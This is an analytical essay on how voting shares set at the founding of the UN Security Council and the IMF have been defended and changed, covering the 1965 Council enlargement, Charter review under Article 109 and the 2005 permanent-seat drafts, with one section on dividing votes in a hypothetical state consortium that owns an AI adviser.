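# Changing the votes of founding members: Security Council seats, IMF quotas and a shared AI adviser

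## What is fixed when an organisation is founded, and who can change it

When states found an international organisation, they decide who will have a seat and how much each vote will count. They base this mostly on each state's strength at the time, meaning its army, its economy and the money it can contribute. The bargain is recorded in a treaty and stays in force even as the states' relative strength changes. A state that has grown stronger will ask for a larger share, which requires another state to take a smaller one. The founders have usually written the rules so that at least the states with the largest shares must agree to any such change.

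In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments short of foreign currency, a country's share of the votes can differ widely from its economic strength. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020), its founding treaty as amended, still include the 1944 list of quotas. A country's quota is the sum it subscribes and the main source of its votes. On that list the United States had 2,750 million dollars of a total of 8,800 million, or 31% (leaving out Denmark, whose quota came later). Britain had 1,300 million, more than China and India together. China now has about 6% of the IMF's votes. Its economy made up 17.7% of world output at current prices in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026).

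States that wanted to own and govern a powerful AI system together would face the same problem of having to divide the votes before anyone knew what the system would be worth, or to whom. We can see what happens to such a division over some eighty years in the older bodies. Two of them, the UN Security Council and the IMF, work so differently that it helps to consider them in turn.

### Seats and vetoes: the Security Council

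The Security Council is the part of the United Nations that can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force. It has fifteen members. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom hold permanent seats and never stand for election. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Article 27 of the UN Charter, as given in the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, requires nine votes for any Security Council decision. On everything except procedure, the permanent members must also concur, so any one of the five can veto a proposal that the other fourteen members support. The elected members can block a proposal only by acting together. Even when the five permanent members agree, they need four more votes, so seven of the ten elected members can stop them by withholding their votes.

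Kenya's president, William Ruto, complained about this arrangement to the General Assembly in September 2026. He contrasted the five nations that hold this power with "the other 188", the Los Angeles Times reported in *A (permanent) seat at the table of power*. Africa has three of the Security Council's elected seats and no permanent one.

States can change the Security Council's membership or voting rule only by amending the United Nations Charter under Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII*. Two thirds of all General Assembly members, or 129 of 193, must first vote for the amendment, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. Two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Council, must then ratify it under their own constitutions, which in many countries requires a vote in the legislature. The amendment then binds every member, including those that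 opposed it.

A permanent member of the Security Council has no veto when the General Assembly votes on an amendment to the UN Charter, and it can lose that vote 192 to 1. It can still block the amendment by declining to ratify it, with no deadline and no duty to give reasons. Ordinary members can also block an amendment, but only if 65 of them withhold their votes. Article 109 offers a second route through a review conference, but amendments proposed there need the same ratifications.

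### Votes by money: the IMF

The IMF's 191 members all vote, but with very different weights. They share 5.502% of all votes equally as basic votes, about 0.029% each. Each member also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account) in its quota. Under an earlier rule, reproduced in a document before the Parliament of Australia, every member had 250 basic votes. Those 250 votes made up a smaller share of the total each time the members raised their quotas, and the fixed percentage stopped this decline.

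Each IMF member country sends one governor, usually its finance minister or central bank chief, to the Board of Governors, which makes the biggest decisions. According to the IMF, the daily business is run by an Executive Board of 25 directors, whom members elect on their own or in groups. Most decisions need a majority of the votes cast, but a change in quotas needs 85% of the total voting power.

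The United States can block a change in quotas on its own, although the Articles don't explicitly give any country a veto. A proposal that needs 85% of the votes fails if members with more than 15% withhold their support. The United States has 16.49%, according to the IMF figures used in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025), which leaves all the other members together with 83.51%. Every other member needs partners to block a proposal, and the table shows the combined votes of a few possible groups, based on the same figures.

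| Members withholding support | Combined votes | Can they block an 85% decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49% | Yes |
| Japan, China, Germany | 17.53% | Yes |
| Germany, France, United Kingdom, Italy | 16.39% | Yes |
| Japan, China, India | 14.85% | No |
| China, India, Russia, Brazil | 13.52% | No |

Any group whose votes exceed the threshold is a blocking minority. The four large European members can form one by acting together, but the four large emerging economies cannot. These emerging economies have the most to gain from a realignment (a change in relative shares, as distinct from a rise in the total).

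A country's power to block a quota change depends on the voting threshold as much as on its share of the votes. The original Articles, reproduced by GovInfo, the US government's archive of official documents, required four fifths of the votes to change a quota, so a country needed more than 20% to block a change alone. The United States held far more than 20% at the founding and holds well under 20% now. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States let its share fall over the years to make room for new members. The founding division of votes has therefore changed a good deal, and the United States kept its veto over quotas only because the threshold rose.

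How much the United States can block with its 16.49% of the vote depends on the majority required. According to the IMF's list of special majorities, amending the Articles or expelling a member needs 85%, so the United States can block either alone. Suspending a member's voting rights needs 70%, so to block that it would need allies with about another 13.5%. In October 2026, GZERO Media linked the Trump administration's unusual friendliness towards the Fund to this structure, in which money buys votes and major decisions need American assent.

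Petróczy measures voting power with the Banzhaf index, which shows the effect of the threshold. A member's score is the number of winning combinations of yes votes that would fail if that member dropped out, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members. At a simple majority, the United States has 23.26% of the power on this measure, well above its share of the votes. At 85%, it has only 2.91%, the same as Japan, China and Germany.

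That is a strange result, since the United States is the only country with a veto. Very few combinations of members reach 85% of the vote, and most of those only just reach it, so losing any large member takes them below the threshold. The index also treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic for finance ministries. I don't think the 2.91% shows that Germany can block a decision as easily as the United States can, since Germany would need other members with nearly ten more percentage points of the vote to join it.

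The index does reflect that a veto only helps a state block decisions. To pass a quota change of its own, the United States needs support from nearly all the other members. Petróczy calculates that a threshold of 58% or 60% would make members' power most closely match their shares of the vote, and advises negotiators to bargain over the threshold as well as the voting weights.

### The share, the rule and the holder

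A founding share is the seat, vote or stake a member receives when an organisation is created. A treaty can protect it in different ways, some much stronger than others.

Under the IMF's Articles, no member's quota can change without that member's consent, but this protects only the amount of the quota, not its percentage of the total. Suppose a country has a quota of 100 in a total of 1,000, or 10%. If the other members raise their own quotas by a total of 250, the country's share falls to 8%. They don't need its consent, provided they have the required 85% of the votes. The World Bank, the IMF's sister institution, protects the percentage too. Vestergaard and Wade, who draw on interviews with the Bank's directors and staff, describe "preemptive rights" in capital increases, which allow any shareholder to veto the dilution of its relative share.

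A Security Council veto is even harder to dilute, because its power doesn't depend on the holder's share of the votes. If the Council grew from 15 members to 25, each permanent member would cast one vote in 25, but it could still block the same decisions.

A treaty can protect the rule for changing shares more heavily than the shares themselves. To amend the IMF's Articles, three fifths of the members, with 85% of the votes, have to accept the change. The United States can therefore also block any attempt to lower the threshold that gives it a veto. Any 77 members can block it too, however few votes they hold, because the other 114 are fewer than three fifths. Every member must accept a change to the rule that a member's quota cannot change without its consent, so even the smallest of the 191 can keep that rule in place. The Charter doesn't need a special clause to protect its amendment rule,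 Article 108, because that article is part of the Charter and can be amended only by the procedure it contains.

The identity of the holder has been the easiest thing to change. The Republic of China was a founding member of the IMF in 1945. After the Communist victory of 1949, its government withdrew to Taiwan but continued to represent China abroad. The General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative in 1971, and the IMF and the World Bank followed in 1980, as the Congressional Research Service recounts. A permanent seat with a veto passed to a government that had fought the previous holder in a civil war, without any amendment to the Charter, which still lists "the Republic of China" among the permanent members. The precedent is narrow because the dispute was over which government spoke for China. No permanent seat has ever passed from one state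 to another simply because the second had overtaken the first.

There is a reasonable case for this protection. A state that provides most of the money for a new body will want to know that the others cannot outvote it the following year. Petróczy cites a model by Blomberg and Broz in which rich countries put more into the IMF when their votes rise with their contributions, because they then have more control over how the Fund uses the money. On that view, granting founding shares is part of what makes the organisation possible. The argument is strongest in the early years and does less to justify continued protection once other members could pay as much.

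### An AI adviser with several owners

An AI adviser, or oracle, is an AI system far better than human experts that answers questions and does not act on its own. A consortium here means a body of states that jointly owns and governs such a system. No such consortium exists, though there are published proposals for international AI projects, so one can only work out its politics by analogy and arithmetic.

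Computing capacity is finite, and if the shared AI adviser is as good as defined, it will receive more questions than it can answer. The members of the organisation that runs it would therefore have to vote on whether each member may ask an equal number of questions or a number in proportion to what it paid, and whether companies and non-members may ask any.

The founding members would also have to settle which questions the adviser refuses. Most governments could probably agree that it should refuse to help make a new pathogen. They would find it harder to agree on whether it should answer questions about the weak points in another member's air defences, or about how to win a trade negotiation against that member.

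Who sees the answers is a separate matter. The asker might keep them or share them with all the members, or the consortium might publish them. A state that can ask freely but must share every answer has a very different asset from one that can ask in private.

Finally, the members would decide when to retrain the model, replace it or switch it off. A new version might refuse different questions or answer the old ones differently, so a vote that looks technical could reopen decisions the members had already made.

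The same blocking arithmetic applies to a shared AI adviser. If five founders start with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10% of the votes, and changing the list of refused questions requires 75%, the founder with 30% can block a change alone, because the others hold only 70%. But the founder with 25% cannot, because the others hold exactly the 75% required.

The effect of the first founder's veto depends on which kinds of question the adviser may answer at the start. If it refuses every kind until the members approve it, the first founder can block approval of new subjects. If it answers everything until the members forbid it, the veto lets the first founder stop the other four from banning a subject, even one that frightens them. Founders would do well to negotiate the starting list as hard as the percentages.

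The first division might matter more in a consortium than it did in the IMF, because an AI adviser's answers could make a member richer or better armed. China's economy grew mostly for reasons that had little to do with its IMF votes, so the Fund's 1944 division could lag behind events without influencing them. In a consortium, a state with wide access at the founding might use it to get ahead, then cite its lead as grounds for keeping its share. It might also ask the adviser how to handle the next negotiation over votes. This is conjecture, and the effect would be much weaker if all members saw all the answers.

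Governments outside the leading AI powers already want a say in how the technology develops. At the same General Assembly meeting where Ruto spoke, Botswana's president, Duma Boko, asked for developing countries to have "a meaningful voice" in setting AI standards, the Los Angeles Times reported. How much a small founding share would hurt such a country depends partly on what it could do without the consortium. China had a good alternative in development finance. The Congressional Research Service reports that its dissatisfaction with its votes in the existing institutions is widely thought to have helped motivate the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where China holds 26.4% of the votes. A state that could build or buy a comparable adviser would also have an alternative, but any other state would have to live with the share it accepted at the start or persuade the others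 to change it.

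## The Security Council enlargement of 1965 and the review conference that was never held

Governments have enlarged the Security Council only once. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add elected seats, raising the Council's membership from 11 to 15, and the change took effect on 31 August 1965. Under Article 108 all five permanent members had to ratify the change, although only one had voted for it.

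### Four more elected seats

The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and 113 on the day of the vote. Kenya and Zanzibar had joined the day before (Schwelb, 1965, *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*). Most of the newcomers were former colonies. According to President Lyndon Johnson's *Special Message to the Senate on Amendments to the United Nations Charter* (1965), African and Asian states made up 13 of the original 51 members and 61 of the 114 members in early 1965.

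These states had two of the Council's six elected seats, plus half of another that Asia and Eastern Europe shared. Because seats were scarce, rival candidates sometimes deadlocked and split a two-year term. Schwelb lists five such elections between 1955 and 1963. After the first, Yugoslavia served in 1956 and the Philippines in 1957.

Resolution 1991 (XVIII) raised the number of elected seats to ten, with five for Africa and Asia, two for Latin America, two for Western Europe and other states, and one for Eastern Europe. It also raised the votes needed for a Council decision from seven to nine, and asked governments to ratify by 1 September 1965. The Assembly adopted it by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions; 76 votes were needed.

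The table shows how each permanent member voted and when it ratified the amendments. The votes come from the roll-call in the UN General Assembly's *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963), and the ratification dates from the official treaty record, the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
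| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| Republic of China | In favour | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, said that his government supported more seats for Africa and Asia but could not accept this way of creating them. The government on Taiwan still held China's seat, but the Soviet Union recognised the government in Beijing and argued that no Charter amendment could be lawful without Beijing's consent. Fedorenko claimed that no permanent member had voted for the resolution, since he did not count Taiwan's vote.

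He also told the Assembly that Moscow had consulted Beijing, which preferred to redistribute the existing seats. Albania's delegate called this a distortion and read out a Chinese news agency report to refute it. Indonesia's delegate quoted a Chinese letter of September 1963 that described Council enlargement and China's representation as entirely different matters.

France's delegate, Seydoux, also wanted the Council enlarged, but he objected that a decision without unanimous support would not bring enlargement any closer. He and Fedorenko both asked the Assembly to postpone the vote.

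Ethiopia's delegate, Gebre-Egzy, refused. He said African states had spent more than six weeks negotiating with the other groups and wanted their position on record before anyone adjusted the text. The delegate of the United Arab Republic (Egypt) wanted to vote first and then negotiate ratification with the permanent members. This is roughly what happened, and it left the reluctant governments holding up a text that 97 states had already endorsed.

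### Why the permanent members ratified

By the time the Soviet Union ratified, some fifty other states had done so. Cuba, Poland, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania, which had all voted against the resolution, ratified in the seven weeks before the Soviet Union did, so the Soviet line had probably changed by December 1964. By early July 1965 the total had passed the required 76, and only the Republic of China, France and the United States could still hold up the amendment. Every state that had voted against it eventually ratified. Portugal and South Africa, which had abstained, are not on the UN's list of ratifications, but the amendment still binds them.

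One common explanation is that decolonisation had changed the Assembly's majority. This accounts well for the 1963 vote, although the African and Asian members were short of two thirds and needed allies. India's delegate thanked the Latin Americans, especially Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, for helping the negotiations. The resolution took no seats away from Latin America, and the African and Asian groups had also promised to respect the existing Latin American seats at the next session if the ratifications had not arrived by then.

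A majority in the Assembly could make it harder to keep the Council as it was, though it could not force a permanent member to ratify an enlargement. Elected members of the Council need two thirds of the Assembly's votes, so a bloc with more than half the membership could keep out any other region's candidate without amending the Charter. Bulgaria's delegate openly suggested redistributing the existing seats as a temporary solution. Johnson told the Senate that a fixed allocation of the new seats would end the pressure on existing ones. The United States therefore had a practical reason to prefer a larger Council, since its allies held several of the existing seats.

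France's reason was different and is the best documented of the five. Schwelb reports a debate in the French National Assembly in June 1965, two months before France ratified. The rapporteur of the foreign affairs committee argued that adding African and Asian members would restore the Council's prestige and make it a counterweight to the General Assembly. He thought the Assembly had taken on too much since its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950, which allowed it to recommend collective action when a veto blocked the Council. The foreign minister made the same case. France has a veto in the Council but only one vote among many in the Assembly, so it stood to gain if business moved back to the Council.

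Another explanation is that refusal would have damaged a state's diplomatic standing. This fits the Soviet case best, though the evidence is circumstantial. Soviet delegates had spent years presenting their country as the champion of the newly independent states, and Albania was now publicly accusing them of using China as a pretext. Beijing then announced that it would not object to the amendments even though it had not yet regained China's seat, so Moscow could no longer blame a refusal on China. The Soviet mission acknowledged the announcement in a 1965 communication that also dismissed Taipei's ratification as legally void.

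No Soviet official seems to have confirmed this reasoning at the time. Schwelb notes that the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told senators that the Soviet Union had not explained its reversal to the United States. There is even less evidence for this explanation in Britain's case. According to Hansard (1965), the record of Parliament, Britain had already announced by March 1965 that it would ratify. Its delegate had earlier complained that governments could not reasonably ratify an enlargement without knowing how the new seats would be divided, which the fixed regional allocation settled.

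The remaining explanation is that the amendment left every permanent seat and veto unchanged. Johnson made this argument when he asked the Senate for its consent. Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, added that the United States would be no more likely to need its veto than before. He was roughly right, since blocking a resolution without a veto had taken five of 11 members (45%) and would now take seven of 15 (47%).

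Schwelb thought Stevenson too optimistic, because his estimate assumed that the United States, Britain and France would vote together, and the United States and France had just taken different positions on the Dominican Republic. The permanent members also gave up some power as a group. Under the old rules, the six elected members needed at least one permanent member's vote to reach the required seven. The ten elected members can now reach the required nine by themselves. They can carry a procedural decision against all five permanent members, and a substantive one if all five abstain, since the Council does not treat an abstention as a veto.

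Protecting the veto was probably necessary for ratification, but it cannot explain why governments changed their minds, because the resolution protected the veto just as fully in December 1963, when four of the five permanent members declined to vote for it. The particular pressures on each government and the growing number of ratifications help explain the timing.

The 1965 enlargement is weak evidence that permanent members would agree to share their veto, because it added only elected seats. A new elected member gives them one more vote to win or lose, but a new member with a veto could block any substantive resolution they wanted to pass, for as long as the Charter lasted.

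### Two permanent seats with new holders

Permanent seats have changed hands twice since the enlargement, both times without an amendment. The Charter text in force since 1965, set out in a protocol (United Nations, 1966), still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members.

The General Assembly voted in October 1971 to give China's seat to Beijing, by 76 votes to 35 with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against but had no veto, because the question was who represented an existing member. The Charter had required China to ratify the enlargement of the Security Council, which Taipei did in 1965, and the enlargement remained in force after Taipei lost the seat.

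The Soviet seat passed to Russia even more quietly. As the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, including the Council seat. The other republics in the new Commonwealth of Independent States supported this, and the Assembly held no vote. Russia kept the veto, though it had only about half of the Soviet population.

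Both successions passed an existing veto to a new holder, so the number of vetoes stayed at five. The other permanent members had to accept the new holder each time, which the United States did unwillingly in 1971.

### A duty to consider a conference

The Charter also provided a way to reconsider all of its terms. Many of the smaller states at the San Francisco conference of 1945 disliked the veto, and Article 109, on review conferences, was partly a concession to them. Augusto Lopez-Claros, who has drafted a blueprint for a second Charter, makes a stronger claim in the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026). He says that 17 states accepted the Charter only once Article 109 promised a review conference within ten years, with an implicit promise to abolish the veto.

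The Charter required members only to consider holding a review conference, whatever delegates told each other in San Francisco. If no conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Security Council could then approve it, so no permanent member could veto the decision to meet.

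At the tenth session in 1955, Iraq's delegate, who had been in San Francisco, argued for a review because the founders had written the Charter in wartime, without knowing what the post-war world would look like. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but it noted reservations among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and "neutralist" members about deciding at that time to hold a conference. These reservations made a firm date unlikely.

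The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* records a British compromise under which the Assembly would declare a conference desirable "at an appropriate time" and appoint a committee to advise on when and where to hold it. A later State Department telegram records that Washington asked Britain to drop that phrase because it might suggest that members had put off the conference indefinitely. Washington also pointed out that its own timetable would delay any conference until at least 1958, which should satisfy British worries about an early one.

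In resolution 992 (X), of November 1955, the General Assembly decided that a review conference would be held at an appropriate time, and set up a committee of all member states to find that time. The Security Council concurred in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, by nine votes to one with one abstention, according to the UN's entry for the resolution. The Soviet Union voted against, but its vote did not block the resolution.

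Eight years later, on 17 December 1963, at the same meeting where the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council, Austria's delegate reported the committee's view that international circumstances were still not "propitious" for a conference. The Assembly agreed, without anyone requesting a vote, to keep the committee and have it report again in two years.

Indonesia's delegate, Palar, said that interest in a review had at first centred on the veto, but shifted to enlarging the councils after many new states joined. He said the quarrel over China's seat then stopped members from settling on a date, because the Soviet Union regarded any amendment without Beijing as illegal. Palar wanted a conference anyway, and pointed out that Article 109 did not require it to recommend anything, so members could simply use it to talk. He also argued that the Charter would never be flexible enough until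 members amended Articles 108 and 109.

His argument shows how little the founders had required. The members met their obligation under Article 109 by discussing a conference in 1955, and their agreement to hold it later left every seat and veto unchanged. Members of Intelsat, the satellite consortium, at least had a duty to renegotiate. A duty to change the arrangement would need a deadline and a default rule for what happens to the shares if members agree on nothing.

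The delay also made a conference harder to call. The simple-majority rule in the Assembly applied only at the tenth session. Calling one now requires the votes of two thirds of the Assembly (129 members, where a simple majority would be 97) and of any nine members of the Council.

A campaign group, the Article 109 Coalition, is trying to assemble those votes. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* gives its timetable: an Assembly resolution in 2027, consultations from 2028, and a conference in 2030. The coalition's funding includes a pledge of A$1.7 million from the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*, a 2026 advocacy article, cites evidence of momentum that includes a Romanian call in the General Assembly to invoke Article 109 and an Indian statement in the Security Council about Charter review.

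These are early signs at most. The coalition's own target for the end of 2025 was six sympathetic governments, far short of 129. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argues that better-designed negotiations could overcome the deadlock. Better design might help start a conference and find proposals that most states could support. Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crisies*, which favours a review, concedes that the process would be long, that all five permanent members would have to ratify the result, and that a review could end in an amendment that narrows the UN's remit.

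## The rival plans of 2005 for new permanent seats

The 1965 enlargement added only elected seats. States that wanted a permanent seat came closest to getting one in the summer of 2005, when the General Assembly debated three rival drafts but never voted on any of them.

### A higher bar and two models

In March 1997 Razali Ismail of Malaysia, then president of the General Assembly, proposed a Security Council of 24 members. He wanted four new elected seats and five new permanent ones, two for industrialised states and one each for Africa, Asia, and Latin America and the Caribbean. The new permanent members would have no veto. The Assembly would first approve the plan in outline, then choose the new permanent members, and finally amend the Charter.

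Opponents of the plan, including Italy and Pakistan, worried about that first step. Under Article 108, a Charter amendment needs the votes of two thirds of all members, but other important questions need only two thirds of the members voting yes or no. Supporters might have passed the outline under the easier rule and then treated the rest as settled. If 40 of the UN's 191 members in 2005 had abstained, the outline would have needed 101 votes instead of 128.

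Resolution 53/30, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in November 1998, ruled this out. The members agreed to take no decision on enlarging the Council without the votes of at least two thirds of all members. An abstention has therefore had the same effect as a no vote at every stage since, including the outline.

After the Iraq war of 2003, Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed a High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change to propose reforms of the UN. Its members could not agree on a single plan for the Council, so in December 2004 they offered two, each with 24 seats and no new vetoes. Model A would add six permanent seats and three elected seats with two-year terms. Model B would add no permanent seats, but would create a new class of eight seats with renewable four-year terms and add one two-year seat.

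A state would have to win its seat only once under Model A, but every four years under Model B, when voters could replace it if another state had become more important. Annan asked governments to choose before a summit of world leaders in September 2005.

### Three drafts

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four (G4), built on Model A. In a joint statement on the website of the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations (2005), they called themselves "legitimate candidates" and promised to support each other. Their draft, *Security Council reform* (United Nations, 2005), had 27 sponsors, including France but no African state. The African Union (AU) followed with *Reform of the Security Council* (United Nations, 2005), which had 43 sponsors, all African. The third draft came from Uniting for Consensus, a group of 12 states that included Italy, Pakistan, Canada and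 Mexico. A United Nations press release gives its terms.

| Draft | Total size | New permanent seats | New elected seats | Veto | Seats for Africa, of either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G4 (A/59/L.64) | 25 | 6 | 4 | New permanent members may not use it unless a review, 15 years later, extends it to them | 6 |
| African Union (A/59/L.67) | 26 | 6 | 5 | New permanent members have the same veto as the existing five | 7 |
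| Uniting for Consensus (A/59/L.68) | 25 | 0 | 10 | Only the existing five have it, and should use it with restraint | 6 |

The G4 and AU drafts divided the new seats among the regions in the same way, except that the AU wanted one more elected seat for Africa. Their other disagreement was about the veto.

The G4 draft did not name the four countries behind it. Within a week of its adoption, any interested state could put itself forward, and within twelve weeks the Assembly would elect the six new permanent members by secret ballot, each by two thirds of all members. The Assembly would then vote on the Charter amendments and send them to governments for ratification. This procedure let a government support the outline without saying which states it wanted, but it also required the G4 to win a two-thirds majority three times. Pakistan's delegate, Munir Akram, predicted that they could lose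 any of the three votes. His speech is in the United Nations' *General Assembly opens debate on ‘group of four’-sponsored draft resolution*.

The G4 also proposed to reword Article 108, which requires all permanent members to ratify a Charter amendment. Under the existing wording, each of the six new permanent members could have blocked later amendments, even without a veto on ordinary resolutions. The G4 wanted the new text to reflect that nobody had yet decided to give the new members a veto.

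Some governments that sympathised with the G4 wanted more than one review. Sweden's delegate, Anders Lidén, suggested recurring reviews at which two thirds of the members could replace a new permanent member that had failed in its responsibilities. New Zealand, the Netherlands and Switzerland also asked for periodic reviews. The G4 draft included only one review and no way to remove new permanent members, so they would have kept their seats until a further amendment removed them. If members could not agree on the veto at the review, the new permanent members would have continued without one.

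Canada's delegate, Allan Rock, objected to permanent seats in principle. He said that no democracy elects someone to office for ever in a single vote, and asked who knew what the world would need in 20 or 40 years, according to the United Nations' *Twenty-eight more speakers state their positions in General Assembly debate*. This is a good objection to adding permanent seats, but it applies equally to the five existing ones, which his group's draft left unchanged.

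Under the Uniting for Consensus draft, an elected member could stand again immediately if its regional group allowed it, so a large country could have stayed on the Council for decades as long as its neighbours kept supporting it. This was unlikely to appeal to the G4, whose neighbours included their main rivals. Brazil's delegate argued that the Council needed major financial contributors as permanent members to be effective, and that adding only elected seats would preserve the status quo.

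### The Ezulwini Consensus

African governments had agreed on their position in March 2005, four months before the drafts appeared. They called it the Ezulwini Consensus, after the valley in Swaziland where their ministers had met, and set it out in the African Union's *The Common African Position on the Proposed Reform of the United Nations* (2005). Most of the document is about poverty, debt, terrorism and peacekeeping, and the passage on the Security Council takes up about a page at the end.

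Most of Africa had no representation in 1945. In 1963, when the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council for the first time, Africa was represented but not in a strong position. Africa's goal is now full representation in all the UN's decision-making bodies. For the Council, the African Union defines this as five elected seats and at least two permanent ones, whose holders would have all the rights of the existing permanent members, including the veto. The five elected seats include the three that Africa already has, as the African Union (2024) explained when it restated the position.

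The AU says that it opposes the veto in principle, but that "so long as it exists, and as a matter of common justice", every permanent member should have it. When the African states presented their draft to the Assembly in July, Algeria's delegate, Abdallah Baali, argued that members should either abolish the veto or extend it to the new permanent members, the United Nations reported. Without it, he said, the new members would have no influence on events, because the existing five would still dominate. He thought that a permanent seat was valuable mainly for its privileges.

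A week earlier, he had also asked how credible a Council would be with three classes of member: permanent with a veto, permanent without one, and elected.

Baali was right that the two kinds of permanent seat would have been very unequal. Under the G4 draft, a resolution would have needed 14 of 25 votes, so a permanent member without a veto could have blocked one only if 11 others also withheld their votes. Any of the existing five could have blocked a substantive resolution alone. But he went too far in saying that the new members would have no influence, since they would have been present for every negotiation, year after year, unlike elected members.

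The African demand also fits badly with the wish to abolish the veto. If six more states had a veto, any one of 11 governments could block a resolution, or block an amendment abolishing the veto by refusing to ratify it. States that had just won a veto would be unlikely to give it up. The case for equal treatment doesn't depend on this, but the demand would have made abolition harder to achieve for African governments that really wanted it.

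The Ezulwini Consensus also says that the AU should choose Africa's representatives, using its own criteria and considering how representative and capable they are. In the African Union's *Sirte Declaration on the Reform of the United Nations* (2005), heads of state added that these members would act in the AU's name and on its behalf. The Charter, by contrast, gives permanent seats to individual states and gives nobody else a right to recall them. Akram cited this difference in the Assembly, saying that the African seats would belong to a region, whereas the G4 wanted seats for themselves.

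The G4 draft left the choice of who would hold Africa's new permanent seats to a ballot of the whole Assembly, and the AU's own draft did not specify how the holders would be selected, so neither gave the AU the right to choose. According to Lederer's (2005) Associated Press report, *US and China Unite to Block G4 Plan*, Africa had three leading contenders for two seats: South Africa, Nigeria and Egypt. Leaving the choice until later probably made it easier for all three to support a common position.

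### The search for 128 votes

The G4 needed the votes of two thirds of the UN's 191 members, or 128 votes. Africa had 53 of those members, which left 138 elsewhere. (The AU also had 53 members, but they included Western Sahara, which has no UN vote, and not Morocco, which has one.) Indian officials expected 40 African votes, according to *G-4 remains focussed on the African Union* (Varadarajan, *The Hindu*, 2005). The table shows how many votes the G4 could have won without any African votes, and then with those 40.

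| States voting for the G4 draft | Votes | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All 138 members outside Africa | 138 | Yes |
| The same, less the 12 Uniting for Consensus sponsors | 126 | No |
| The same, less the United States and China as well | 124 | No |
| These 124 and 40 African states | 164 | Yes |

Africa and the 12 sponsors of the rival draft could therefore have defeated the G4 together, even if every other country had voted yes. The count of 124 yes votes is also generous, because it includes all the hesitant governments in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. With 40 African votes, the G4 could have lost 36 of those governments and still won.

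Both sides knew this. "It's not possible for any group to get two-thirds by itself," India's foreign minister, Natwar Singh, said in mid-July, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. According to the United Nations' *Press conference by Japan's foreign minister* (2005), his Japanese counterpart, Nobutaka Machimura, said that Japan could not reach two thirds without African support.

The most determined opponents were the G4's regional rivals. Italy opposed a permanent seat for Germany, Pakistan opposed one for India, South Korea opposed one for Japan, and Argentina and Mexico opposed one for Brazil. A permanent seat would have given a neighbour a lasting higher status. The opponents also made a broader argument, which Akram expressed by saying that 11 states would have permanent seats while the other 180 competed for 14. This gave small countries with no rival among the G4 a reason to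 vote against the G4's plan, although most of those countries rarely sit on the Council under the present rules either.

The campaign became bitter. Italy's delegate, Marcello Spatafora, accused a G4 donor country of telling another government that it would cancel a development project because that government had co-sponsored the rival draft. He named neither country but called for an inquiry. Machimura dismissed the accusation as "negative campaigning" and would not discuss it. He also denied that Japan's promise in April to double its aid to Africa over three years was connected to its candidacy.

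Among the permanent members, France sponsored the G4 draft, and Britain promised to vote for it but said it did not want more vetoes. The United States supported a permanent seat for Japan but opposed the draft. Its delegate, Shirin Tahir-Kheli, said that a larger Council might be less effective and that the Assembly should not vote on any plan yet, even one based on American ideas. Russia wanted the widest possible agreement and a Council of little more than 20 members.

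China objected mainly to Japan. It held that Japan had not atoned for its wartime conduct, and the Japanese prime minister's visits to a shrine that honours war dead, including war criminals, had just worsened relations. In June the Chinese ambassador, Wang Guangya, called the G4's plan a "dangerous move", according to *China Against German UN Reform Plans* (2005), a report by the German broadcaster DW. He saw many good points in Italy, Mexico and Pakistan's plan, which included no new permanent seats.

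On 2 August, Wang met the new American ambassador, John Bolton, on Bolton's first full day in the job. Wang said afterwards that they had agreed to make sure the G4 did not have enough votes. Lederer quoted him as saying they would lobby separately because "we have different friends in different parts of the world".

### London and Addis Ababa

G4 and African ministers had met in London on 25 July to try to merge their drafts. According to an Indian official, they talked for 12 hours. Under their compromise, the Africans would drop their demand for an immediate veto, and the G4 would accept a Council of 26. Africa would share the extra elected seat in rotation with Asia and Latin America rather than hold it alone.

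Reports differ on whether this was an agreement. Gardiner (2005) wrote that night for the Associated Press, in *Nations Divided Over U.N. Security Council*, that the two sides had failed to agree. Two days later Machimura told reporters in New York that they had agreed. Varadarajan's account probably explains the difference: Nigeria, which chaired the AU, accepted the terms, but Egypt, Algeria, Libya and Kenya refused. Djibouti and the Seychelles objected at first and then gave way.

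The AU works by consensus, so the compromise needed the approval of an emergency summit in Addis Ababa on 4 August. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, urged the other leaders to negotiate, "unless our objective is to prevent any decision". He warned that Africa would lose more than any other region if no decision was made. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that 46 of the AU's 53 members had sent officials.

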